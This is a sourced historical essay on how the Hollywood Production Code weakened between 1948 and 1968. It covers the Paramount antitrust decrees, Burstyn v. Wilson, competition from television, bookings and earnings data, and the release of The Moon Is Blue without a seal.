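# The Decline of the Hollywood Production Code, 1948 to 1968

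## How the Production Code was enforced, and what the courts changed in 1948 and 1952

The Motion Picture Production Code was the American film industry's own set of moral rules. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), adopted it in 1930 and began to enforce it strictly in 1934. The association became the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) in 1945 and replaced the Code with age ratings in November 1968. The Code was commonly called the Hays Code after Will H. Hays, who became head of the association in 1922. No law required producers to follow it, but by the late 1930s almost every American film complied. The Code's influence weakened after 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled against the largest studios in an antitrust case.

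### Why the studios preferred their own rules

Public censorship came before the Production Code. In 1907 Chicago set up a censor board with legal power to cut or ban films before they were shown. Other cities copied it, and Pennsylvania, Ohio and later New York created statewide boards. The historian Clayton Koppes, in *Show Stoppers* (2012), treats these boards as a business problem. A company that sold the same film across the country could not make a different version for each board. The boards also covered some of the most valuable markets, and their decisions affected neighboring states because a distributor's regional office often served territory on both sides of a state line.

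The industry challenged censorship in court. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, a distributor argued that Ohio's censorship law violated freedom of speech, and devoted 51 of the 63 pages of its brief to that claim. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 1915. Justice Joseph McKenna called the movies "a business pure and simple", but as Koppes points out, that was only part of his reasoning. McKenna accepted that films could carry ideas, but held that they were also "capable of evil", like the theatres and circuses that governments had long controlled. After *Mutual*, the companies could fight censorship only through politics, or by making it look unnecessary.

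In 1922 Hays ran the campaign against a proposed state censorship board in Massachusetts, and voters rejected it by 563,173 to 208,252. No state passed a major censorship law after that. Sound then made films harder to cut. Removing a shot from a silent film seldom hurt the story, but removing dialogue could make a scene unintelligible, so studios had reason to settle objections while a film was still a script. They also wanted a single version of each film for all audiences. Britain restricted some films to adults, but the American companies had borrowed heavily to build large theatres and did not want to turn customers away.

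### From script to seal

Daniel J. Lord, a Jesuit priest, and Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, wrote the Code. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s, reprints its three general principles:

- No picture should lower the moral standards of those who see it, so the audience's sympathy must never go to crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin.
- Films should present correct standards of life, subject only to the needs of drama and entertainment.
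- Films should not ridicule law, whether divine, natural or human, or create sympathy for breaking it.

More detailed rules on crime, sex, vulgarity, costume, religion and other subjects followed. Joseph Breen, the Catholic layman who ran the Code's enforcement from 1934 to 1954, once told a new employee not to waste time reading any of this, declaring, "I am the Code!" His colleague Jack Vizzard thought Breen was technically correct, since a rule about divine, natural and human law could cover almost anything.

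The Code was weakly enforced for its first four years. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and studios short of money released franker films to win audiences back. A studio that disliked a decision could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios, who had reason to be lenient because they might soon need to appeal themselves. In 1934 the MPPDA abolished the jury and created the Production Code Administration, headed by Breen. Appeals now went to the MPPDA's board of directors in New York, where few succeeded.

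A producer first sent the office a script, or sometimes the play or novel to be adapted. The office usually replied within days, listing what broke the Code and suggesting ways around each problem. The producer accepted some changes and contested others until the two sides agreed. After shooting, the staff watched the finished film and, if satisfied, issued a certificate of approval, known as the seal. Outright refusals were very rare. The studios paid for the office, which gave Breen a reason to find solutions, and they needed his approval to reassure churches, legislators and theatre owners.

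### Why a voluntary code was binding

In the late 1940s the industry still described this work as "purely voluntary", in a statement reproduced on the website *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. By then the office had handled more than six thousand feature films in almost fifteen years. The description was true in a narrow sense, because a producer who stayed outside the association and wanted nothing from its members could ignore the office, but very few producers were in a position to do so.

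Members agreed to submit their scripts and finished films and to release nothing without a seal. This also affected independent producers, who normally needed one of the large distributors to get a film into theatres. From 1935 to 1940, eight companies took 95 percent of domestic film rentals (the part of ticket receipts that theatres pay to distributors), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Motion of the United States* (2019), which relies on earlier work by the business scholar Michael Conant.

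A studio that released a film without a seal faced a $25,000 fine, but the fine alone is a poor explanation for two decades of obedience. The sum was not large for an expensive film. Around 1950, the producer Charles Feldman paid Tennessee Williams sixteen times as much for *A Streetcar Named Desire*, according to *Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a French account of the Code's decline. A company could also avoid the fine by leaving the association, as United Artists did for a time in 1953 to release *The Moon Is Blue*.

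Theatre ownership explains more about how the Code was enforced. Five companies, known as the majors, made and distributed films and owned theatres: Paramount, Loew's (the parent of MGM), Twentieth Century-Fox, Warner Bros. and RKO. Justice William O. Douglas described the extent of their holdings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948). Their most important holdings were in first-run theatres, which showed films on their initial release and charged the highest prices.

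| Market | Position of the five majors |
|---|---|
| Whole country, 1945 | Interests in 3,137 of 18,076 theatres, about 17 percent; these paid 45 percent of the domestic rentals received by the eight defendants |
| 92 cities with more than 100,000 people | Links to at least 70 percent of first-run theatres; 38 of these cities had no independent first-run theatre |
| Cities of 25,000 to 100,000 people | Interests in 577 of 978 first-run theatres, about 60 percent |
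| About 300 other towns, mostly smaller | An operator linked to one of the majors had every theatre in town |

If the majors' theatres all turned away a film that had no seal, it would lose at least 70 percent of the first-run theatres in the large cities, including every one in 38 of those cities. In most of the others, an independent first-run theatre could still show it. Where none did, the film would have to open in cheaper theatres that normally showed films weeks or months old. Screen time was scarce even there because of block booking, under which distributors rented a film only to theatres that agreed to take others as well. An independent owner had therefore often committed much of the season in advance.

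These figures measure what the majors could withhold, but not the actual loss on any particular film, and the 45 percent refers to rentals on the defendants' own releases. The Department of Justice cites the same opinion for a claim that the majors controlled 70 percent of national box-office receipts, but Douglas gave no figure for national receipts. His 70 percent was a share of first-run theatres in big cities.

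It is less clear whether the association still penalized theatres by 1948. Koppes describes the $25,000 fine as a penalty for studios that released a film without a seal. A separate fine on theatres that showed such a film may have lapsed about 1942, but that date is unconfirmed. If the association had already dropped the theatre fine, the courts cannot have removed it in the antitrust case, and the majors' theatres were formally free to book films without a seal while the majors still owned them. They would then have refused for commercial reasons, namely the studios' common interest in preserving the Code and the fear of trouble with the local parish.

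That fear had some basis. In 1933 and 1934 the Catholic Church organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged each year to stay away from immoral films. From 1936 its New York office published ratings every two weeks. The ratings were A-I (unobjectionable for everyone), A-II (unobjectionable for adults), B (objectionable in part) and C (condemned). A C rating could lead to denunciation from the pulpit, pickets and pressure on theatres to cancel the film. Most studios sent their films to the Legion before release, and many recut them to avoid a bad rating. When Cardinal Dougherty of Philadelphia told Catholics to boycott the cinema altogether, receipts at neighbourhood theatres fell by 15 to 20 percent. Koppes doubts that the Church could have kept up a national boycott for long, but he thinks even a short one would have ruined companies already deep in debt.

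Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, sees the events of 1934 as the end of a long negotiation in which economic concerns counted for more than the content of films, though historians have often described them as a surrender to the Church. Koppes argues that the Code office gave the studios the discipline that any cartel needs, since a studio could otherwise gain on its rivals by making a more daring picture. Conant (1982), in *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered*, made the strongest claim, that the majors used the Code to reinforce an illegal cartel, because a newcomer with a controversial subject could not expect to find a national distributor. If he was right, breaking the cartel should have weakened the Code.

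### United States v. Paramount

The Justice Department sued the five majors in 1938 under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. It also sued Columbia and Universal, which made and distributed films, and United Artists, which only distributed them. A settlement with the majors in November 1940 suspended the case and limited block booking to groups of five films. The government returned to court after the settlement's three-year trial period, and in 1946 a panel of three district judges found that all eight companies had broken the law. The Supreme Court decided the appeals on 3 May 1948.

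Douglas upheld most of the findings. The defendants had conspired to fix minimum ticket prices. They had imposed unreasonable clearances (waiting periods between a film's first run and its later ones), which protected expensive theatres from cheaper competitors. The majors had jointly run theatres that should have competed with one another. Some distributors had licensed films to whole theatre circuits in a single deal, so the owner of one small cinema had no chance to bid, and had given the big circuits better terms.

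All the defendants except United Artists had practised block booking, and the Court condemned that too. Copyright gave a company a monopoly over each film separately. Douglas reasoned that when a theatre had to take a poor film to get a good one, the company was using demand for the good film to sell the poor one, and so gained more than copyright allowed. Distributors could still sell films in groups, as long as a theatre could take one and refuse the rest. This was probably the ruling's most direct consequence for the Code, because an independent theatre now had a legal right to leave gaps in its schedule and could fill them with films from anywhere.

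The Supreme Court did not order the majors to sell their theatres. The district court had rejected a sale and instead required distributors to auction each film, theatre by theatre. Douglas threw out the auctions because he thought they would draw judges into the daily running of the business and favour the bidders with the most money, which meant the majors. But the district court had rejected a sale partly because it expected the auctions to work, so the Supreme Court set aside its findings on monopoly and divestiture (the separation of the theatres from the studios) and told it to reconsider both. This time the district court was to examine the first-run market and what the conspiracy had gained there. The majority also declined to hold that owning production, distribution and exhibition together was illegal in itself.

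Conant and *Crise du dispositif* both wrongly say that the Supreme Court ordered the separation. Koppes wrongly describes a unanimous order in 1947, but Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in part and would have kept nearly all of the district court's decree.

Justice Douglas's 1948 opinion in United States v. Paramount Pictures did not deal with the Code. Douglas wrote that he had "no doubt" that the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press covered films, but he thought the question had little bearing on a dispute about which theatres got the first-run business.

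### The decrees and the sale of the theatres

The lower court ordered the separation company by company. RKO settled on 8 November 1948 and Paramount on 3 March 1949, both before any further hearings. Warner, Fox and Loew's continued to contest the case. The district court decided against them in July 1949, in an opinion by Judge Augustus Hand (1949), and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment on 5 June 1950. Warner's decree followed on 4 January 1951, Fox's on 7 June 1951 and Loew's on 7 February 1952. The decrees also barred the defendants from fixing ticket prices, block booking films and licensing them to whole theater circuits.

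These are the dates of legal obligations, and the theatres changed hands later. United Paramount Theatres, Paramount's former theatre company, described its *Annual Report 1952* (1953) as its third, which suggests that it began operating separately in 1950. The encyclopedia entry *Stanley Warner Corporation* gives 30 January 1953 as the date Warner's new theatre company was formed. Loew's seems to have conformed after Warner, although the magazine Time called Warner the last of the five to do so. Around 1957 the trade paper Motion Picture Daily reported that officers of Loew's were still due before a federal judge to work out how to divide the company's stock. For RKO and Fox, the decrees fix only the earliest possible date.

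Divestiture happened slowly, which limits what it can explain. When *The Moon Is Blue* opened without a seal in 1953, at least one major studio had not finished divesting its theatres. The decrees lasted until 7 August 2020, when an *Order* by District Judge Analisa Torres (2020) granted the government's request to terminate them but kept the bans on block booking and circuit deals for another two years.

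### Burstyn v. Wilson

Joseph Burstyn, a distributor independent of the big companies, brought the challenge to public censorship. He imported *The Miracle*, a short Italian film that Roberto Rossellini had made in 1948 from a script by Federico Fellini. In the film, a simple-minded herder named Nanni meets a bearded tramp and takes him for Saint Joseph. He gets her drunk and abandons her, and she believes her pregnancy is a miracle. The villagers taunt her with a mock religious procession, and she gives birth alone in a deserted church.

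*The Miracle* opened in Manhattan in 1950, and the Legion attacked it at once. *Crise du dispositif* describes the dispute that followed. A threat to the theatre's licence stopped the screenings until a New York court ruled that the city's licence commissioner had no power to censor films. Cardinal Spellman of New York then denounced the film as blasphemous, and the state's education commissioner withdrew its licence on the ground that it was "sacrilegious". Burstyn lost two appeals before he reached the Supreme Court.

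In 1952 the Court decided for him and abandoned the reasoning of *Mutual*. Justice Tom Clark wrote that films were an important means of communicating ideas and that the First and Fourteenth Amendments protected them, even when they were made for profit, since newspapers were sold for profit too. Even if films could do special harm to the young, a subject the Court returned to in 1968, Clark did not think this justified censorship as broad as New York's. He also found the ban on sacrilege unworkable, because a censor would have to choose among competing religious views and would tend to follow the most powerful and insistent church.

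The censor boards survived and could still demand to see films in advance, and Clark left room for action against obscene ones. But after 1952 the Court ruled against the boards almost every time. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required a censor to prove that a film was not constitutionally protected and, within a short, fixed period, either to license the film or to go to court.

Neither ruling directly affected the seal. The First Amendment restrains governments, and the MPAA was a private body. Neither ruling stopped it from requiring a seal or fining a member that released a film without one, and neither case tested whether such a fine was lawful. The Legion remained free to organise boycotts. The rulings did outlaw the forced sale of films in blocks, the majors' joint control of the first-run theatres, and state bans on films as sacrilegious. The studios also lost part of their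 old argument that without the Code, government would impose stricter censorship. Court records can show which of these pressures remained legal, but they contain almost no evidence on whether a theatre manager with a free week in 1953 wanted to book a film without a seal, or why most studios kept applying for one.

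## Television, foreign films and the sale of the theatres in figures

Theatre managers' willingness to book films without a seal depended partly on how badly they needed films and customers, and in the 1950s many were short of both. Americans bought about 90 million cinema tickets a week in 1946 and about 40 million in 1960, according to *Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*. The 1960 figure was lower than even that of the 1933 slump. Film output also fell, and a quarter of the theatres closed.

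| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold per week | 90 million (1946) | 40 million (1960) | down 56 percent |
| Films the studios made per year | 320 (1950) | 189 (1959) | down 41 percent |
| Theatres | 1950 | 1959 | down about 25 percent |
| Independent producers | 40 (1945) | 165 (1955) | up about fourfold |
| Homes with a television set | about 9 percent (1950) | about 90 percent (1960) | up about tenfold |

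The number of independent producers is unconfirmed, and the attendance figures are rough estimates. In 1946 the president of the MPAA admitted that the film business "probably knows less about itself than any other major industry". Silver (2010) quotes this remark in *Economic Effects of Vertical Disintegration* as a warning about the data.

Taxes, as well as the Paramount case, encouraged the growth of independent production. Postrel, in *Hollywood Shows How Antitrust Laws Can Flop*, writes that the best-paid studio employees faced marginal tax rates of up to 90 percent. A star who took a share of a film's profits instead of a salary could pay the lower capital gains rate, and so had a reason to leave the studio payroll regardless of who owned the theatres.

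### Television and the missing audience

Television is the usual explanation for the fall in cinema attendance. Respress (1973) writes in *The New Motion Picture Rating Code and Its Effects on Teenage Audiences* that the number of television sets quadrupled in the 1950s while admissions fell by half, and calls the effect on the film business devastating.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. The usual estimate for 1950 is about 60 million tickets a week, so theatres had already lost 30 million of the 50 million they would lose by 1960. Fewer than one home in ten had a television by then. If those households had gone to the cinema as often as everyone else and then stopped completely, weekly sales would have fallen by only about 8 million. The real effect may have been larger, because early set owners lived mostly in big cities and had neighbours in to watch, but it probably does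 not account for 30 million. The fall of one half that Respress gives also looks too steep for the 1950s alone, since a drop from 60 million to 40 million is a third.

The later years also fit the television explanation poorly. Digital History's *Post-War Hollywood* reports that attendance halved within seven years of 1946, which implies about 45 million by 1953. Over the next seven years, television spread from fewer than half of American homes to nine in ten, yet attendance fell by only about 5 million more. Because the population was growing, attendance might have recovered without television, so the small decline may understate the damage television did.

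Something else must have kept people away from theatres in the late 1940s. Digital History points to veterans who married, had babies, went to college and bought houses in the suburbs. According to Silver, American disposable income rose by 40 percent between 1947 and 1953, but much of the new money went on houses, cars and appliances, and the large first-run theatres were in city centres that many of their customers had left.

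Television probably affected the Code more by changing who still went to the cinema. The studios' policy of one version for all ages depended on families buying tickets. Respress argues that television took over as the main supplier of family entertainment, which left the studios looking for a new identity as well as new income. Parents whose children could watch free programmes at home had less reason to pay for a harmless film, and once many families had stopped coming, a studio had less to lose by offending them. The studios also sold their old films to television, where two decades of pictures made under the Code competed with their new ones. Broadcasters depended on advertisers, who had little to gain from offending anyone, so a film on an adult subject offered something that viewers could not get at home.

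Adult subjects were only one way to compete with television. The studios also spent heavily on 3-D, stereophonic sound, very wide screens, musicals and biblical epics, none of which required any change to the Code. Attendance continued to fall. Competition from television can explain why studios wanted to offer something different, but not why some of them chose sex and drug addiction over biblical epics. To make that choice, they needed some sign that adult films would sell.

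### Italian films and the New York office

One such sign was the success of Roberto Rossellini's *Open City* in 1946, before either court ruling and before television had an audience. Rossellini had shot it in the streets of Rome as Fascist rule collapsed, with two professional actors and a budget of about $18,000. It included drug dealing, a lesbian relationship, torture and executions. *Crise du dispositif* reports that it took $3 million in the United States and won the New York film critics' prize for best film. Rossellini's *Paisan* and Vittorio De Sica's *Shoeshine* confirmed American interest in such films, and *Shoeshine* won a special Academy Award.

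This was a very high return for such a cheap film, but the audience was still small by Hollywood's standards. If tickets cost 50 cents on average, $3 million represents six million admissions, about as many as American theatres sold in half a day in 1946. Foreign films played mainly in art houses, specialised theatres with a regular city audience. The income from these theatres could support an independent distributor but was too small to sustain a major studio.

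The Code office granted all three films seals without difficulty. The Legion of Decency gave them a B rating, which was surprisingly mild, since 1946 was also the year of bitter disputes over the American films *The Outlaw*, *Duel in the Sun* and *Forever Amber*. *Crise du dispositif* takes its explanations from Gregory Black, a historian of the Legion. According to Black, the characters were sympathetic people who had survived the war and resisted fascism. The Vatican also quietly favoured films that set a good priest against the fascists, at a time when critics were attacking its silence about the Holocaust.

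The explanation most directly related to the Code is administrative. Arthur DeBra, who ran the Code office's New York branch, viewed European imports there in place of Joseph Breen, to avoid shipping reels to Hollywood and back for a few East Coast theatres. Breen had to treat every decision as a precedent, because studios would ask for anything a rival had been allowed. DeBra judged an Italian film by how its likely audience of enthusiasts would react, and gave little thought to what MGM might demand next. In effect, he was classifying films by audience more than twenty years before the industry adopted such a system, without any rule providing for it. But the Code office still refused a seal to De Sica's *Bicycle Thieves*.

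The success of *Open City* shows that some Americans would pay for adult films in 1946, but not whether theatres would take a film without a seal. Evidence of that comes from a decade later, when distributors used subsidiaries that had never joined the MPAA to release films they could not release themselves. Columbia released *And God Created Woman*, a French film starring Brigitte Bardot, through Kingsley International in 1957. United Artists had a similar subsidiary in Lopert Films, and MGM released *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary in 1966.

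By 1957, then, at least one large distributor expected enough theatres to show a film without a seal to make it worth the trouble. But Columbia must still have valued the seal, or at least its standing in the association, because otherwise it would have released the film under its own name.

### Prices and bookings after the theatre sales

If the majors had kept such films out of their theatres, selling the theatres should have allowed the films to be shown there. Several economists have studied the effects of the sales, but none set out to study the Code.

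Gil (2015), in *Does Vertical Integration Decrease Prices?*, collected prices, revenues and ownership for 393 theatres in 26 cities from issues of the trade paper *Variety* between 1945 and 1955. Theatres owned by a studio charged less and sold more tickets than independent ones, and their prices rose faster after the studio sold them. Gil favours an explanation called double marginalization. A company that owns both the film and the theatre sets one ticket price to maximise its total profit. When different companies own them, the distributor adds a margin to the rental and the theatre adds a second margin to the ticket, so customers pay more and fewer of them come.

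This result is awkward for the Supreme Court, which had condemned the defendants for fixing minimum prices. Higher ticket prices probably explain only a small part of the fall in attendance. Silver estimates that a 10 percent rise in prices reduced attendance by only 3 or 4 percent in these years, so at that rate prices would have had to rise several times over to halve the audience.

Bookings bear more directly on the question of the seal. In *The Impact of Bundling on Product Variety*, Gil used more than 142,000 observations from the same sample's weekly records to test whether theatres changed what they showed. He compared each theatre with its own past and allowed for differences between cities and between years, so a change that affected all theatres equally, such as a bad year for the industry, should not distort the comparison. Theatres that had belonged to a major moved towards other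 studios' films, while independent theatres did not change their mix. The number of films shown per theatre rose after 1949. In one version of the abstract, Gil called the findings on the former studio theatres preliminary.

Gil found no sign of the expected increase in bookings of imports and independent productions at independent theatres after the ban on block booking. This weakens the argument that the ban opened the market by itself, at least in large cities before 1955. The finding is not conclusive, because this kind of study counts a shift from one studio's films to another's as variety even if every film has a seal, and a few bookings of films without a seal would hardly show among 142,000 observations.

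Theatres may have had fewer studio films to choose from. In the late 1930s the average film stayed at an American theatre for just over two days, and most programmes were double features. At that pace, a theatre used more than 320 films a year. The studios could still supply roughly that many in 1950, but not in 1959. Many theatres must have held films longer or dropped the second feature, but others had good reason to look beyond the studios for films. Silver blames the Paramount case for part of the shortage, arguing that studios without guaranteed outlets faced more risk, made fewer films and charged more for them. The timing is uncertain because Silver says in one place that the studios had all parted with their theatres by 1951 and in another that the process lasted until 1957. Only the later date fits the decrees.

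### Did the majors keep outsiders out?

The argument that theatre ownership protected the Code depends on the majors having shut out other companies' films. *Vertical Integration during the Hollywood Studio Era* (Hanssen, 2010) rejects the general claim that they did. Hanssen found booking sheets for 23 Warner-owned theatres in Wisconsin for the 1937–38 season, covering 1,950 first-run screenings of 361 films. Warner's own films filled only 16 percent of the playing days, less than MGM's 18 percent. Columbia, Universal and United Artists, which owned no theatres, together had about 23 percent.

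Hanssen asked why, in that case, a studio would own ordinary theatres at all. Nobody knew whether a film would draw a crowd until it opened. When a film failed, the theatre gained by replacing it early, but the film's distributor lost rentals. Hanssen argued that a distributor with its own theatres could accept this more easily, because its theatres gained when they dropped other companies' failures. The booking sheets broadly support his argument. The Warner theatres ended 16 percent of the majors' runs before the minimum period in the contract, against 6 percent for the three companies without theatres. MGM was an exception, which Hanssen's averages don't show. Its rate was 8 percent, the same as that of United Artists.

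Hanssen wrote in an earlier draft of *Vertical Integration During the Hollywood Studio Era* (2008) that the three companies evidently had no trouble booking their films into the majors' theatres. The published version makes the point more generally and adds evidence from the stock market. It cites the economists De Vany and McMillan, who found that shares in film producers fell by 4 to 12 percent when the Supreme Court ruled in 1948, whether or not the company owned theatres. If the majors had been holding Columbia and Universal back, their shares should have risen.

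None of this applies to films without a seal. Columbia, Universal and United Artists owned no theatres, but they worked within the same Code as the majors. All 361 films in the Wisconsin sample came from the eight defendants, although those companies released only 71 percent of American features between 1937 and 1946. The other 29 percent got no screen time in the sample. Many of these were low-budget westerns and serials that a first-run theatre might have refused on their merits, so their absence does not prove a boycott, but it also gives no support to the idea that the theatres were open to every distributor. Economists also had no share price to examine for a small importer like Joseph Burstyn.

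The majors' grandest theatres were also much less open to other companies' films than the ones in Wisconsin. In Manhattan that season, the Capitol, the Paramount and the Strand showed only their owners' films in the early runs before general release, and at the Roxy the owner's films made up three-quarters of the total. These runs generated the publicity that sold a film to the rest of the country.

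One detail in Hanssen's account suggests that theatre managers, as well as head offices, were an obstacle to films without a seal. Managers of Paramount's theatres could cancel a Paramount film without asking permission, and RKO's theatres could refuse an RKO film that they thought unsuitable for local audiences. A manager with that much freedom could easily have refused a film without a seal, and a new owner would not necessarily have made him more willing to risk the parish priest's objections.

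### High compliance until the mid-1950s

*Moral Regulation and Cultural Production* (Jia and Strömberg, 2025) compares American films from before and after strict enforcement of the Code began in July 1934, using foreign films to check whether tastes were changing everywhere. American films became much more compliant after 1935 and stayed that way for two decades. Filmmakers adapted partly by making fewer dramas and more westerns and action films. Leading characters were less often women or working class. Companies with larger markets responded more strongly.

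Jia and Strömberg measured compliance with the Code by having a language model score plot summaries from the film database IMDb, according to *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, a Japanese blog post about their study (himaginary, 2025). *Baby Face* (1933), in which a working-class woman gets ahead by seducing men, scored 2 because the story does not clearly punish her. *All About Eve* (1950), which condemns the ambition and deceit it portrays, scored 8.

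That is a reasonable test of the Code's first principle, that sympathy should not go to wrongdoing, but a poor test of much else the Code office argued about, because plot summaries seldom record details of dialogue or costume. Films could become franker in both while their endings stayed moral and their scores stayed high. The scores for famous films may also partly reflect their reputation, if the model recognised the titles.

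The two decades of compliance that began in 1935 ended in about 1955, seven years after the Paramount ruling and three years after the ruling on *The Miracle*. If either ruling had quickly freed Hollywood's storytelling, compliance should have fallen sooner. A slower effect is possible, because the majors were still disposing of theatres in the mid-1950s. But by then most homes had television and Breen had retired, so a decline beginning around 1955 would fit several explanations equally well. Comparison with foreign films helps less here than it did for 1934, when one rule changed at a known date.

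Politics may also have kept the scores up. From 1947 Congress investigated communists in Hollywood, and studios blacklisted hundreds of people. Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, found that even filmmakers nobody had accused avoided progressive subjects. Monogram, a low-budget studio, shelved a film about Hiawatha because his peacemaking might look like communist propaganda. This fear would affect films' political tone more than their sexual morals, but a studio nervous about Congress had little desire to fight the Legion as well.

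The effects of television and the theatre sales are hard to separate because each affected the other. Paramount wanted television licences, and *Crise du dispositif* argues that it settled early because the federal regulator would not have granted them to a company defying the Supreme Court. Falling attendance then made theatres hard to sell at a reasonable price, which according to Silver delayed the remaining sales. National totals cannot separate the two effects, but a comparison between cities might. The regulator stopped approving new television stations from 1948 to 1952, so some cities had several stations while others had none, and the majors' theatres changed hands at different dates. If films without a seal first found bookings in cities where the theatres had been sold but television had not yet arrived, that would suggest the Paramount case did more than television to weaken the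 Code.

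## Films released without a seal: The Moon Is Blue and The Man with the Golden Arm

A few films opened without a seal, and their bookings and earnings are the most direct evidence of how a refusal affected a film commercially. Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* was an early case. The Code office thought the film showed too much of Jane Russell's breasts. According to *Sex, Violence and Hollywood* (Stanley, 2019), Hughes encouraged conservatives to demand a ban because he expected the publicity to help. He held the film back in 1941, showed it for a week in 1943 and had a hit with it in 1946. The office had approved a cut version, but the association withdrew the seal in 1946 because of Hughes's advertising.

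Joseph Burstyn, the importer who later brought the *Miracle* case, released *Bicycle Thieves* without a seal after refusing to cut a shot of a boy about to urinate against a wall and a scene in a brothel. But the film was Italian, with subtitles, and its natural market was the art houses, where a seal mattered least.

The cable channel TCM's history of *The Moon Is Blue* (1953), which draws on the Code office's own file, calls it the first major American film released successfully without the office's approval. It was first in a narrower sense than its reputation suggests. Its distributor, United Artists, was not one of the five major studios and owned no theatres. United Artists had also left the MPAA by the time the film opened, so no member of the association openly broke the rule.

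### The refusal of The Moon Is Blue

In F. Hugh Herbert's comedy, a young actress meets an architect at the top of the Empire State Building and goes back to his apartment. She spends the evening discussing seduction and virginity with him and an ageing playboy from upstairs. She remains a virgin, and the architect proposes the next day.

Joseph Breen rejected *The Moon Is Blue* two years before the film opened. Paramount sent him the play in 1951, soon after it opened on Broadway. On 26 June he replied that nearly all its humour depended on a "light and gay treatment" of illicit sex and seduction. He accepted that nobody in the play was seduced, but objected to its general attitude, which he thought broke the rule against presenting "low forms of sex relationship" as accepted or common. He gave the same answer later that year to Jack Warner and to the playwright, F. Hugh Herbert. Otto Preminger,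 who had directed the play, submitted a script in December 1952, and Breen called it "unapprovable" on 2 January 1953.

The letters in the file do not support the popular story that Breen refused *The Moon Is Blue* because of the words "virgin" and "pregnant". TCM reports that he considered words such as "virgin" and "seduce" merely vulgar. Removing them would not have met his objection, because most of the comedy consists of people talking cheerfully about seduction. Abram Myers, who represented independent theatre owners, thought Breen had applied the Code correctly, because it said that seduction was never a proper subject for comedy.

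Preminger could ignore Breen because United Artists had given him complete artistic control, along with 75 percent of the profits in return for deferring his pay. TCM reports that the contract originally required a film that could get a seal, and that United Artists later dropped the clause. *Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)* says there was no such requirement. The company was not risking much, because Preminger shot the English and German versions together for about $375,000, not counting deferred pay. That was less than Charles Feldman had paid Tennessee Williams for *A Streetcar Named Desire*.

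On 6 January 1953 Preminger and Herbert met the Code office staff and said they would go ahead, since the play had toured the country without public protest. They removed a reference to marijuana and added a line condemning the playboy's way of life, but kept the plot and the tone. Breen refused the seal on 10 April. Preminger replied on 13 April that nobody at the previews in Pasadena and Westwood had objected to the film's morals. *Crise du dispositif* dates the refusal to 21 April, which cannot be right, because Preminger had already replied to it by then.

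The MPAA's board rejected his appeal on 15 May. *Crise du dispositif* argues that the board had little choice, whatever it thought of the film, because granting a seal to a producer who had publicly defied Breen would have destroyed the office's authority. United Artists then left the association and so avoided the fine.

### Which theatres booked the film

In March 1953, before Breen had seen the finished film, *Variety* (1953) named *The Moon Is Blue* as a likely test of whether theatres would book a film without a seal. *Variety* thought the Code had already lost its means of enforcement because the theatres were now separate companies and the studios no longer had to make sure they showed only approved films. *Harrison's Reports* (1954), a paper for theatre owners, also recalled that a film without a seal could not play in the important theatres before they were separated from the studios.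 Neither paper explained whether a fine or only custom had kept such films out. *Variety* also treated the separation as complete, although Loew's still had its theatres.

The Legion of Decency made it harder for *The Moon Is Blue* to succeed without a seal. *Crise du dispositif* reports that most of the Legion's volunteer reviewers voted for a B, which would have made the Legion more lenient than the Code office. Its officials did not want that, and on 9 June Father Patrick Masterson gave the film a C (condemned), the first for a Hollywood film since *Forever Amber* in 1947. Masterson died the same day, and his successor, Thomas Little, told local leaders that the film's success or failure would reveal the Legion's strength. Little also reminded them that Catholics had pledged to avoid theatres that showed condemned films, a part of the pledge that had fallen out of use after 1934. A theatre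 that booked the film could therefore lose Catholic customers for its other films too.

On 1 July Variety reported that United Paramount and Stanley Warner had booked the film anyway, beginning with theatres in Buffalo and Atlantic City. *Crise du dispositif* adds National Theatres and counts 2,400 theatres in the three chains, though the number that showed the film must have been smaller.

| Chain | Link to a studio in July 1953 | What it did |
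|---|---|---|
| United Paramount | Separate from Paramount since about 1950 | Booked the film |
| Stanley Warner | Separate from Warner since January 1953 | Booked the film |
| National Theatres | Probably separate from Fox since 1952 | Booked the film, but its Fox West Coast theatres declined it |
| RKO's theatres | Probably separate from RKO since about 1951 | Refused it in some regions |
| Loew's | Still joined to MGM | Refused it in some regions |

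The date for RKO is inferred from *Variety*, whose reports of the studio's losses treat the theatres as part of the same company only up to 1950.

The pattern gives some support to the view that the Paramount case opened theatres to films without a seal. All three chains that booked the film had probably separated from their studios, while Loew's, which had not, turned it down in some regions. But RKO's theatres, which no longer belonged to a studio, refused it too. The comparison cannot prove much, because only Loew's was still tied to a studio, and it may have shown the film in other regions. TCM attributes Fox West Coast's decision to the Legion's C rating, which suggests that the missing seal was not the main obstacle there. *Crise du dispositif* goes too far in saying that weak Catholic protests deterred no theatre owner.

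Cardinal Spellman had priests in the New York archdiocese read a letter calling The Moon Is Blue "an occasion of sin". In November, The Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1953) reported that 68 theatres in and around the city, belonging to 13 circuits, were about to open it anyway.

### What it earned

*The Moon Is Blue* did strong business from the start. Variety reported that it was giving the Woods theatre in Chicago its biggest week in two years. Later accounts often say that the film made $4 million, without specifying whether this means ticket sales or rentals. The figure probably came from a United Artists forecast. According to Harrison's Reports' *Modernization of Production Code Advocated by Goldwyn* (1954), the company expected in January 1954 a domestic "distribution gross" of about $4 million, which means rentals. A later trade chart put rentals at $3.5 million.

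Ticket sales were much higher, at more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks, according to an advertisement for the film in Motion Picture Daily (1953). The advertisement also claimed that the film had taken 81 percent more than *High Noon* in 68 cities, although the advertiser had chosen the cities. Even the lower rentals figure was about nine times the production budget, before distribution costs and deferred pay.

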